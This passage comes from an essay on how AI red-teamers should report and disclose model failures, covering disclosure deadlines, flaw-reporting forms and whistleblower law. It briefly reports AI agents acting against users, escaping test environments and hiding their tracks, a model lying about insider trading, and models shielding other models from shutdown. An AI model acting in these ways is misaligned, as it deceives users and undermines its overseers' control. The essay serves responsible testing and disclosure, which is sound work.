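A defender of early publication could answer that one example proves that something can happen. Researchers who found a model lying about insider trading described their result as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how common such lies were. Such a proof may be enough to justify more testing. Palisade Research defends its own field in a similar way, but concedes that existence proofs reveal less than it would like about when and why models misbehave.

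Later events also supported the early warnings. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of the agents broke out of test environments or tried to cover their tracks. If researchers had waited for conclusive evidence before saying anything, developers would have had less time to prepare. But these incidents don't prove that the earlier researchers had the right explanation.

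Summerfield and colleagues agree that releasing preliminary findings is sometimes useful. They accept anecdotes as illustrations but want researchers to say how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. A tester can usually gather this information within a day for a chatbot, so the rule would rarely delay an urgent warning by much.

### What strict screening can miss

A tester who refuses to publish anything unconfirmed will also withhold some true warnings. If nobody had time to read the judge's 67 flagged transcripts, a rule against publishing anything with less than a 50% chance of being real would keep them all private, including the 18 real failures. The tester could at least publish an estimate of how many of the 67 are real, and say that nobody had checked the individual cases.

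A rule that requires testers to reproduce every failure before reporting it can also give the developer too much power. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run the internal model behind most of the agents. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have kept them silent by continuing to refuse access. When a developer won't allow the one test that could settle a question, the tester should be free to publish the existing evidence and say why they couldn't get more.

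Screening may also become one-sided. A contracted tester might check an alarming result five times because the client will dispute it, but accept a reassuring result after one check because nobody is likely to challenge it. The published report would then make the system look safer than the evidence justifies. To avoid this, the tester could decide before starting how much evidence each kind of conclusion needs. A finding of "no serious failures" can also mislead people, for example when it is based on a broken test.

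Screeners discard some real failures because they don't recognise them as harmful. A tester looking only for forbidden advice could have dismissed GPT-4o's voice imitation as an odd glitch. A fraud specialist would probably have seen the danger sooner. Testers can reduce this risk by recording why they rejected each candidate failure and asking people from other fields to review the rejects.

A quick look is unlikely to find missed failures if they are rare. In the same example, the judge left 933 transcripts unflagged, two of which contained real failures. A reviewer who read 100 of them at random would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one failure, and would need to read about 640 for a 90% chance. Having each specialist search for problems in their own field would often work better than having them all read a random sample.

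### Labelling and correcting uncertain findings

Testers can publish a candidate failure and label it as unconfirmed. Suppose the label makes readers more cautious, which reduces the harm of a false alarm from 1 to 0.5 and the benefit of a true warning from 3 to 2. The threshold for publishing, measured as the probability *p* that the failure is real, then falls from 25% to 20%. At a *p* of 27%, the expected value of publishing rises from 0.08 to about 0.18.

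That assumes people who repeat the finding keep the label. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of an Apollo Research post on whether models recognise tests, which opened by saying that its analysis was less rigorous than a published paper. Other people still cited it as firmer evidence than it was. If news reports drop the label, a false alarm may do its full harm, while experts who read the original remain cautious about a true one. In the numerical example, publishing would then have a value of 0.27 × 2 − 0.73 × 1 = −0.19, which is worse than silence.

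The tester should put the uncertainty in the sentence that people are most likely to quote, not only in a warning at the top of the report. For example, "The agent deleted a log in 3 of 200 runs, possibly because its instructions were unclear" is harder to misuse than "The agent destroyed evidence" followed by a page of qualifications.

Testers should be especially careful with memorable explanations. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human behaviour from their training data, avoiding what looked like harm to others, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity". They presented these only as possibilities, but readers are much more likely to remember AI solidarity than a pattern in the training data. A tester with no evidence for the most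 exciting explanation can leave it out of the announcement and study it first.

It also helps to publish enough detail for others to check the finding, as long as the detail isn't dangerous. DeepMind's team could rebuild Palisade's experiment before seeing its code because Palisade had released transcripts. Nobody could do the same for the TaskRabbit story. In complex cases, a tester can publish the basic facts first and the causes later. The Decoder reports that METR suggests this for serious incidents, since a full investigation could take weeks or months.

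Anyone who publishes an uncertain finding takes on a duty to correct it. Rule 3.8 shows how this duty could work in stages. If a prosecutor learns of new and credible evidence that a convicted person is probably innocent, they must promptly disclose it and, if the conviction was in their own jurisdiction, investigate or try to have someone else investigate. If the evidence becomes clear and convincing, they must try to put the conviction right. A tester could likewise announce a serious doubt about a published finding as soon as it arises, then withdraw the finding if further checks show it was wrong.

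The correction should reach the people who heard the original claim. A tester who has briefed politicians should contact them again rather than quietly edit a web page. Palisade published further experiments and acknowledged that ambiguous instructions might explain some of its results. Its later fundraising appeal listed the news coverage and the citation in Congress but left out DeepMind's findings, which would have given donors a fairer picture.

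Testers who correct their mistakes well can justify publishing earlier. If a prompt correction would undo 40% of the harm from a false alarm, *C* falls from 1 to 0.6, and the threshold in the original example falls from 25% to about 17%. A tester who has never withdrawn a finding can't assume the same reduction, because they may have been unusually accurate or bad at admitting mistakes.

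## Who should be told of a confirmed failure, and when?

A tester who has confirmed a failure could tell the developer, other developers whose models may have the same fault, a government body or the public. Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whom to tell first and how long to wait before publishing. Most have settled on *coordinated disclosure*: first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after an agreed or fixed delay. This works well for some AI failures, but others have no fix to wait for.

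### How security researchers came to set deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, according to its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Keeping these flaws secret hid them from attackers, but it also let companies put off repairs, because their customers didn't know about the flaws. Some researchers lost patience and chose *full disclosure*, publishing every detail at once. Companies then had to make repairs quickly, but attackers could use a flaw before it was repaired.

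CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, that as a compromise it would publish each flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the company had fixed it. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would withhold *exploits*, the code or examples that show how to use a flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the period at 45 days, with exceptions such as for flaws that attackers are already using.

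Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made a 90-day deadline the best-known standard. Until 2019 it published the details of a flaw after 90 days or when the company fixed it, whichever came first. Willis (2020), of Project Zero, announced a trial in which the team would wait the full 90 days even after an early fix, partly to encourage more thorough repairs. Under the rule it adopted in 2021, if a company fixed a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix to give users time to install it (Google Project Zero, *90+30 policy*). If the company fixed the flaw on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77.

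Project Zero abolished the extra 30 days in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now publishes technical details 90 days after reporting a flaw, even if it hasn't been fixed, and the deadline will get much shorter.

Anthropic is also shortening its deadlines (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*), as is GNOME, a free desktop software project (Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*). The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the companies responsible. It gives those companies less time when an earlier repair has failed (TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022)). OpenAI sets no fixed deadline but reserves the right to publish (*Scaling coordinated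 vulnerability disclosure* (2025)).

| Who reports the flaw | Time before publication |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| GNOME | 30 days since August 2026 |
| Zero Day Initiative (2022 policy) | 120 days, or 30 to 90 after a failed repair |
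| OpenAI | Open-ended by default |

The Anthropic and OpenAI policies cover flaws that the companies find in other people's software. They don't set a deadline for a tester who finds a fault in Claude or ChatGPT.

### Do deadlines protect users?

By 2020, companies were meeting the 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported to them, according to Security Magazine. The deadline probably helped, but the figure has no comparison group, and a company might hurry to fix anything that Google reported. GNOME's security coordinator, however, found that maintainers usually either fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or missed the 90-day deadline, so the last two months of secrecy did little good.

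Waiting is dangerous if someone else finds the flaw in the meantime. In April 2026 the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy an online shop's goods for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* also describes a Linux flaw that a researcher had agreed to keep secret for five days while others prepared fixes. Within hours, people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it, and attacks followed before the fixes were ready.

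Language models make such coincidences more likely, because many people now search the same software with similar tools. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding a particular flaw. Their chance of finding it within 90 days is about 12%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 5%, the 90-day chance rises to about 48%, and cutting the deadline to 30 days lowers the chance of discovery before the deadline to about 20%.

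Publishing a flaw can also be dangerous. After a team published another Linux flaw in late April, attackers were using it within days. Even a published repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. Anand used a language model to turn a repair for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. These cases are good evidence that both secrecy and publication can fail, but they don't show how often each does.

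A deadline also doesn't provide more people to do the repairs. Companies told Project Zero that a short deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". GNOME's coordinator stopped taking new cases in November, and the project had no replacement lined up.

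Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether serious flaws need a shorter deadline. Project Zero argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That seems right. A serious flaw does more harm whether attackers discover it during the wait or read about it before the company repairs it, so severity alone doesn't favour an earlier date. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws may still help a busy company decide what to fix first.

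### Why AI failures are harder to disclose

**Many AI failures have no patch.** A programmer can usually fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines, but there are no such lines to correct when a chatbot complies with a cleverly worded request. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that it may not be feasible to prevent them all. A developer can add a filter or retrain the model, but this may only make the failure rarer.

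If publication depends on a fix, the tester and the developer have to agree on what counts as fixed. They may disagree, for example, about a jailbreak that used to work in 5% of attempts and now works in 0.1%. Project Zero stopped waiting for fixes partly because it could no longer manage such negotiations, even over ordinary software. AI testers have more reason to set a publication date in advance and keep to it. They should also rerun the test shortly before publishing, because Google found that a failure can disappear and return as a model's training changes.

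**One attack may work on several developers' models.** If a tester tells one developer and publishes as soon as that developer has fixed the fault, attackers can use the method on the other developers' models. The tester can't assume the developer will warn its competitors, because *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with one another.

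The tester should tell all the affected developers at about the same time and give them the same deadline. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If 12 organisations receive the details and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%.

**Nobody can recall open weights.** The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, and companies that host the model can switch to it, but a criminal who has downloaded the old version can keep using it. Delaying disclosure gives honest users time to switch but doesn't make the old copies safe.

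**Keeping some failures secret does not hinder attackers.** Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) gives racial bias in medical imaging as an example of an AI flaw. Attackers gain little from learning that a system misreads some patients' scans, but hospitals need to know as soon as possible. The same is true of a chatbot that gives dangerous mental health advice. A tester might give the developer a few days to point out errors, but keeping such a failure secret for 90 days would leave patients at risk.

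AI testers should decide separately when to announce that a failure exists and when, if ever, to explain how to cause it, as security researchers have begun to do. Since 2025, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week, giving only the company, the product and the dates. Willis (2025) calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". For example, one entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows only that Apple received a report about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026 and has until 28 January. Project Zero publishes the technical details when the deadline expires, even if the flaw has not been fixed.

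Withholding the attack method weakens the pressure that a publication deadline puts on the developer. A company has a strong reason to hurry if it expects everyone to learn how to attack its product, but an AI developer that expects only a general warning may be willing to accept the bad publicity. The tester can restore some of the pressure by stating in the warning whether the developer has reduced the failure, and by how much.

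### Where can testers send reports?

Of 264 companies that make AI products, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). Among policies that dealt with AI, 90% accepted reports of model theft, but only 45% accepted reports of harmful output, 27% reports of jailbreaks and 17% reports of false statements by the model. Most public incidents concern harmful content, so companies are often least willing to receive the reports that matter most to users.

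The 2025 proposal that Longpre and Appel summarise would deal with this in four ways.

The first is a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name any policy the flaw violates, and include tags to help the developer judge its urgency. For harmful outputs, the tester would also report how often they occur. FLARE-AI, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues released in 2026, turns this into an online form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. They developed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including several AI developers.

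The first questions on the FLARE-AI form are whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the user to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. Even possessing the evidence may be a crime, so a tester who finds such a failure can't follow the usual advice to save every output.

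The proposal would also set rules of engagement requiring testers to avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and report responsibly. In return, developers would promise not to take legal action against testers who followed them. Google's policy on prohibited uses of its AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, but this exception is narrower than a general promise not to sue.

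The third part is a reporting programme at each developer that covers more than security flaws and lets testers stay anonymous while they discuss a fix. Google had received over 140 reports about its generative AI products by late 2024, and about one in six led its product teams to act. Its programme now covers security flaws and certain kinds of abuse, as Kotheimer and Di Bartolo describe in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*. OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeats all five of its biological safety questions, but only to approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement (*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*).

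Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allowed anonymous reporting. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the person reporting had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to deal with first.

The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone affected, decide how long sensitive flaws should stay private, and help settle requests for more time. FLARE-AI can send some reports, but when it launched in July 2026 it was a demonstration that delivered them to only a few organisations, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It doesn't store reports centrally, and testers decide who receives them.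 A tester who needs someone to negotiate a disclosure date with six developers still has to look elsewhere, perhaps to CERT/CC, which runs a platform for coordinating the disclosure of software flaws, though it is less clear who would negotiate if the flaw were bias in a model.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including the chipmaker Nvidia, has started a different kind of exchange. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), members must report incidents, including near misses, in which AI agents break into other organisations' systems or disclose confidential information. This would help with accidents like those testers had in the summer of 2026, but it does not give outsiders anywhere to report a jailbreak.

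### How much should the public learn?

The Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks evaluators should publish as much as they safely can. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating the purpose of an evaluation, the methods, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. The institute would withhold dangerous data, attack techniques that would help malicious people, and test questions that developers might train future models on. Evaluators who withhold a dangerous set of questions could instead explain how they wrote and checked it, and perhaps include some harmless examples.

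Google leaves more of the choice to the person who finds a flaw. It asks for reasonable notice before publication and rewards only those who give it time to fix the flaw, but it describes its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". According to *Expanding Transparency*, Google will by default publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. This rule doesn't help the public learn about failures that Google can't fix or doesn't consider eligible for a reward.

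It can be reasonable to leave some findings unpublished. If a tester has already shown that rewording a request gets past a filter, the public learns almost nothing new from a hundred more rewordings, and each one gives attackers something else to try. The tester can publish the number of attempts and the success rate instead. This keeps to the Canadian institute's default, because readers still learn how weak the filter is. They would not learn this if the tester left out the whole subject because the individual examples were trivial.

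### Reporting a dangerous biological or cyber failure

The Canadian institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and developers, who may need the full details to fix a fault. Applied to a model that helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the distinction might work like this:

| Information | Public | Trusted body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
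| Model, version and safeguards in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General kind of danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts, successes and uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who judged the answers, and their expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and technique | No | If needed to check the finding | Yes |
| The dangerous answers themselves | No | Only if essential, through a secure channel | Only staff who need them |

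For example, a public report could state: "With its normal safeguards, the model gave useful help with a restricted biological task in 12 of 100 attempts, according to two specialists." Readers could work out that the true rate is probably between about 6% and 20%. They would not learn the organism, the step involved, or the wording of the request, each of which would save an attacker some work.

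When UK AISI reported that it had got around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, the public learned how much protection the safeguards gave, but attackers also learned that trying might be worth the effort. Publishing the time is usually still right, because without it readers can't tell a six-hour bypass from one that took six months.

A vague description can also reveal more than its author expects. If a language model can help turn a software patch into an exploit in half an hour, it may also help someone reconstruct a jailbreak from a few hints. Before publishing, the tester could give the draft to a colleague who hasn't seen the attack and ask them to spend a day trying to get past the safeguard. If something in the draft helps the colleague succeed, the tester should remove that detail.

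Readers have to take a report on trust if they can't see the evidence. A government institute or an outside specialist who has seen the prompts and answers could publicly confirm that this evidence supports the conclusion. Sending the full report to everyone on a distribution list would be careless. Longpre and colleagues warn that collections of unfixed flaws could attract attackers. It is safer to send each developer a short notice first, and the dangerous details only after the developer has named someone who can receive them securely.

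A cyber failure may require two reports. If a model finds a real flaw in somebody else's software during a test, the AI developer needs to know how the model behaved. But only the software's maintainers can repair the flaw, so the red-teamer should report it to them under the ordinary rules of coordinated disclosure.

### One failure from report to publication

Google researchers found security flaws in Vertex AI, the company's platform for building and running AI models, and Google fixed them. The researchers then checked another large cloud provider, found similar flaws in its system for tuning models, and reported them through that provider's normal disclosure process. Google Cloud published an account of the work, including some design changes that make Vertex AI harder to attack. If the researchers had checked only their own product, the published account might have shown attackers where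 to look in the other provider's.

The Vertex AI flaws were ordinary security flaws that engineers could repair. A jailbreak is harder to deal with. Suppose a tester confirms that one way of wording requests gets useful help with biological weapons from company A's and company B's chatbots and from company C's open-weight model. The tester has signed no confidentiality agreement and sets a 30-day deadline.

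- **Day 0:** The tester asks each company for a secure contact, then sends all three the technique and the date of the public report. A government institute also receives the details, so that it can check the finding.
- **Day 7:** A short public notice names the three products and gives the dates, but does not describe the failure.
- **Day 12:** Company A says it has fixed the fault. The tester repeats the attack 200 times without success, so the failure rate is now probably below about 1.5%. The tester asks A not to describe its new filter yet, since that could help people attack the other two models.
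- **Day 25:** Company B asks for two more weeks. The tester refuses to move the date, because the report will leave out the technique and B's customers need to know about the risk, but agrees to mention when B expects to finish.
- **Day 30:** The tester publishes the failure rates, the result of A's repair and B's expected date. The report also warns that C has released a safer version of its model, but that copies of the old one remain vulnerable. The technique stays private for as long as those copies are dangerous.
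- **Day 44:** The tester tries the attack on B's repaired chatbot and adds the result to the public report, whether or not the repair has worked.

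## What should a tester do if the client forbids disclosure of a serious danger?

An unaffiliated tester can set a publication date and keep to it, but a contracted tester has usually promised to keep the developer's information confidential. Under OpenAI's published terms, for example, even the assessors' own results are confidential. The promise becomes a problem if the tester finds a fault that could seriously hurt people and the developer will neither fix it nor let anyone warn them. The people in danger never agreed to the contract, but the developer might not have given the tester access without it.

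### When may other professionals break a confidence?

American lawyers have an exception to confidentiality for serious dangers. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6(b)(1) lets a lawyer reveal a client's information as far as necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", but doesn't require it. Some states are stricter. Under North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, a lawyer "is required to reveal" what is needed to prevent such harm. According to Flatt's *Disclosing the Danger*, every state has some version of the exception.

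The Association's rule used to cover only *imminent* death or injury. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations* gives the example of a company that dumps plutonium, which may take years to poison anyone. Its lawyer had to keep quiet under the old rule but may now speak. The current rule covers slow harms, but they must still be "reasonably certain," which is a high standard. If a model gives useful help with biological weapons, there might be a 1% chance that someone will use it to kill thousands of people, which is a terrible risk even though the deaths are far from certain.

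Engineers have a stricter duty to report danger, and it applies at a lower threshold. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the US National Society of Professional Engineers makes public safety "paramount". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer "shall notify" the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The code's confidentiality rule allows disclosures that the code itself requires.

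Under the IESBA Code for accountants, an accountant who suspects that a client has broken the law raises it with management, then if necessary with those who oversee management, and urges them to put it right. If they don't, the accountant may report the matter to an appropriate authority, unless the law forbids it, and may also need to resign. An accountant who believes that an imminent breach would cause substantial harm to the public may go to the authority immediately. Local law sometimes requires these reports.

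AI testers could sensibly combine the engineers' threshold with the accountants' sequence. Lawyers need strong secrecy because people must be able to tell them about past crimes, whereas a developer hires a tester to look for dangers. Requiring that someone has broken the law, as the accountants do, would exclude too many dangers. In a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

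But a tester who adopted such a rule would have only a moral justification for breaking a contract. They would still need legal protection if the developer sued.

### Which whistleblower laws cover testers?

The European Union has the broadest protection. Its Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. It covers self-employed people and the staff of contractors and suppliers, who may report another organisation that they deal with at work. It also protects the organisation that a whistleblower works for, so a developer can't lawfully punish a testing firm because one of its staff made a protected report.

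Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the Directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. To be protected, the tester needs reasonable grounds to believe the report is true, and can go to an authority without telling the developer first. Article 15 of the Directive also protects people who go public if an authority has failed to act in time or is unlikely to deal with the breach, if they risk retaliation for reporting to an authority, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

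A dangerous model might break no EU law, however, and then the Directive doesn't apply. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, adds that the Directive protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. An American tester working for an American developer may therefore have no protection. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may also be slow to apply the new rules.

Testers can report breaches of the AI Act to the European AI Office, which enforces it against developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to these developers, including contractors (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Since August, the Office has been able to demand documents, examine the model, order the developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. According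 to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

California offers testers much less protection. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers' employees but not contractors or evaluation providers, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An analysis for the California Legislature described an earlier version that also protected contractors. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few external testers fit that description.

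SB 53 forbids contracts that stop a "covered employee" from reporting a catastrophic risk to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester's confidentiality agreement remains in force, but the tester can make sure the developer's safety staff receive the finding. Any covered employees among them could then report it to those authorities with legal protection.

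The U.S. Congress is considering a wider law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would protect independent contractors as well as employees. No contract could take the protection away. But because the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the person for the work, it would stop a developer from retaliating against a freelance red-teamer it paid directly, but not against the staff of a testing organisation. METR's refusal to take developers' money would therefore not help its staff here.

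Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, propose that the bill protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, paid or unpaid. They point out that Congress already protects the employees of federal contractors, and that the Supreme Court extended a law on shareholder fraud to the staff of public companies' contractors. The current bill protects reports only to the employer, regulators, law enforcement and Congress. They would also protect public disclosure when other routes have failed or a serious danger is imminent.

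Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and does not appear to have passed since. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The table applies if each person reports a breach or danger that the law covers and EU law governs any contract in the first column.

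| Who makes the report | EU Directive | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Freelance tester paid by the developer | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Employee of a testing organisation | Protected | Not protected | Not protected from the developer |
| Unaffiliated tester | Probably not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

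Two older American rules give testers some help. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. A tester might rely on these rules if a developer had lied to investors about a fault it knew of. Neither rule protects a tester who goes to the press.

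### What if the developer's lawyers hire the tester?

A developer can make a red-team report harder for outsiders to obtain by having its lawyers commission it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. Courts sometimes extend it to experts who help a lawyer understand the client's affairs, as they did for an accountant in *United States v. Kovel* (1961). A related rule protects material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

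The developer's lawyers might therefore ask a tester to help them judge whether the company would be liable for harm the model caused. They would tell the tester to report only to them and would mark every document as privileged. Someone who later sued the developer might never see the report.

Marking a report as privileged doesn't guarantee that a court will agree. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had overseen the work. The court thought the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The same reasoning might apply to a developer that tests every model before release. Privilege also protects communications rather than the underlying facts, so a claimant could test the model independently. If the developer quotes the favourable parts of the report in public, it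 may lose the privilege for the rest.

Legal privilege can also weaken a tester's protection, because the Whistleblower Directive doesn't override privilege laws and may not protect a tester who discloses a privileged report. A tester who finds a deadly fault should describe it in writing to the lawyer who commissioned the test. That lawyer has separate professional duties and may be free to disclose the fault, or in North Dakota might have to. Before accepting such a job, the tester can ask for two contracts, one for the legal advice and another for ordinary testing that the developer does not claim is privileged.

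### What protects unaffiliated testers?

An unaffiliated tester has no client to forbid disclosure, but the developer might sue them or close their account just for testing its system. A *safe harbour* is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from this.

Developers' promises of legal protection are strongest for security research, where bounty programmes commonly agree not to sue people who follow their rules. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their systems as authorised and to relax any terms of use that would prohibit such testing. Other promises are narrower. OpenAI's public safety bounty, for example, excludes general jailbreaks, so someone who finds one shouldn't assume that the programme's protections apply.

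Even a generous promise leaves several risks:

- A developer that promises not to sue may still close the tester's account. In 2024 Longpre and other researchers proposed that developers also protect good-faith testers from suspension.
- A developer can't waive other people's rights. If the tester's prompts lead an agent to break into someone else's website, the website's owner can still sue.
- Prosecutors make their own decisions. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told them not to charge good-faith *security* research under the main federal hacking law, but it is less clear how this applies to someone testing for bias or bad medical advice.
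- A safe harbour may apply only if the tester waits for permission to publish. Someone who accepts that condition may end up with the same conflict as a contracted tester.

The Whistleblower Directive probably won't protect a tester who found the fault in their spare time, because it covers information that people acquire through their work. The tester can still alert the authorities. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a complaint tool that any person or organisation can use, though only for systems that are exclusively the AI Office's responsibility.

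### Whom to tell, and in what order

A contracted tester who has confirmed a serious danger should normally start with the people who can remove it while revealing the least:

1. **The client's senior staff.** The tester writes to someone with the power to stop the release or withdraw the product, and gives a date by which they need an answer.
2. **The board.** Directors may not know about the danger, and they can overrule the managers who want to keep it quiet.
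3. **A regulator or government institute.** A regulator may be able to order a fix, while an institute such as UK AISI can check the finding. The tester should get legal advice before this step, because it may breach the contract.
4. **Public withdrawal.** The tester announces that they have stopped working for the developer, without revealing what they found. Even this may breach a contract whose terms are confidential.
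5. **Publication.** The tester tells people what they need to know to protect themselves, and leaves out everything else.

The tester should skip any step that can't help in time. Suppose a European developer sells hospitals an AI assistant, and EU law governs its contract with the tester. In 30 of 1,000 test questions about children's medicines, the assistant recommends ten times the correct dose, and a paediatrician confirms the errors. The true error rate is probably between about 2% and 4.3%. Hospitals ask the assistant about 2,000 such questions a week, so they get about 60 dangerous answers. If staff catch 95% of them, three children a week receive an overdose. The developer says the next version will fix the problem in 17 weeks, and forbids the tester to tell anyone. At that rate, about 51 children will receive an overdose before the fix.

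These numbers justify moving quickly. The tester writes to the chief executive on Monday and asks the company to switch off dosage answers by Tuesday evening. When the company refuses, the tester writes to the board and gives the board until Thursday. On Friday the tester reports the fault to the medical device regulator, and to the AI Office if the product is within its remit. According to eucrim, the AI Office may take 14 working days to say whether it can handle a case. About eight more children would receive an overdose in that time, so the tester shouldn't wait for the answer before taking other steps.

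Public withdrawal would do little good here, because hospitals would learn that a tester had left but not that they should check the doses. A private warning to the hospitals would reveal less than publication, but the tester could lose their legal protection. The Directive protects internal reports, reports to authorities and public disclosures, and a private message to customers doesn't clearly fit any of these. If the regulator won't warn the hospitals within a day or two, it may be safer for the tester to publish a short warning to check every children's dose. The tester has good grounds to claim an imminent danger, and the Directive covers breaches of product safety law. If the tester were wrong, hospital staff would spend some time checking doses unnecessarily.

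If the same thing happened in California, SB 53 would not protect the tester. Even the developer's safety staff could not report the overdoses as a catastrophic risk. The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading control. These 51 overdoses would happen one at a time and would not be any of the kinds covered.

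The Californian tester should still tell the regulator and, if it doesn't act, warn the public. The harm is serious and almost certain, a short warning would prevent most of it, and the developer has refused to give one. The tester might have to pay damages, but if they kept the promise, three children a week would be harmed.

If the model gave useful help with a biological weapon, the tester should instead give the technique only to authorities that can handle it securely. If the authorities did nothing, the tester could still publish a general warning. The tester would also have less reason to rush if the developer had not yet released the model, unless the developer's staff or selected customers were already using it.

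### Would testers lose access?

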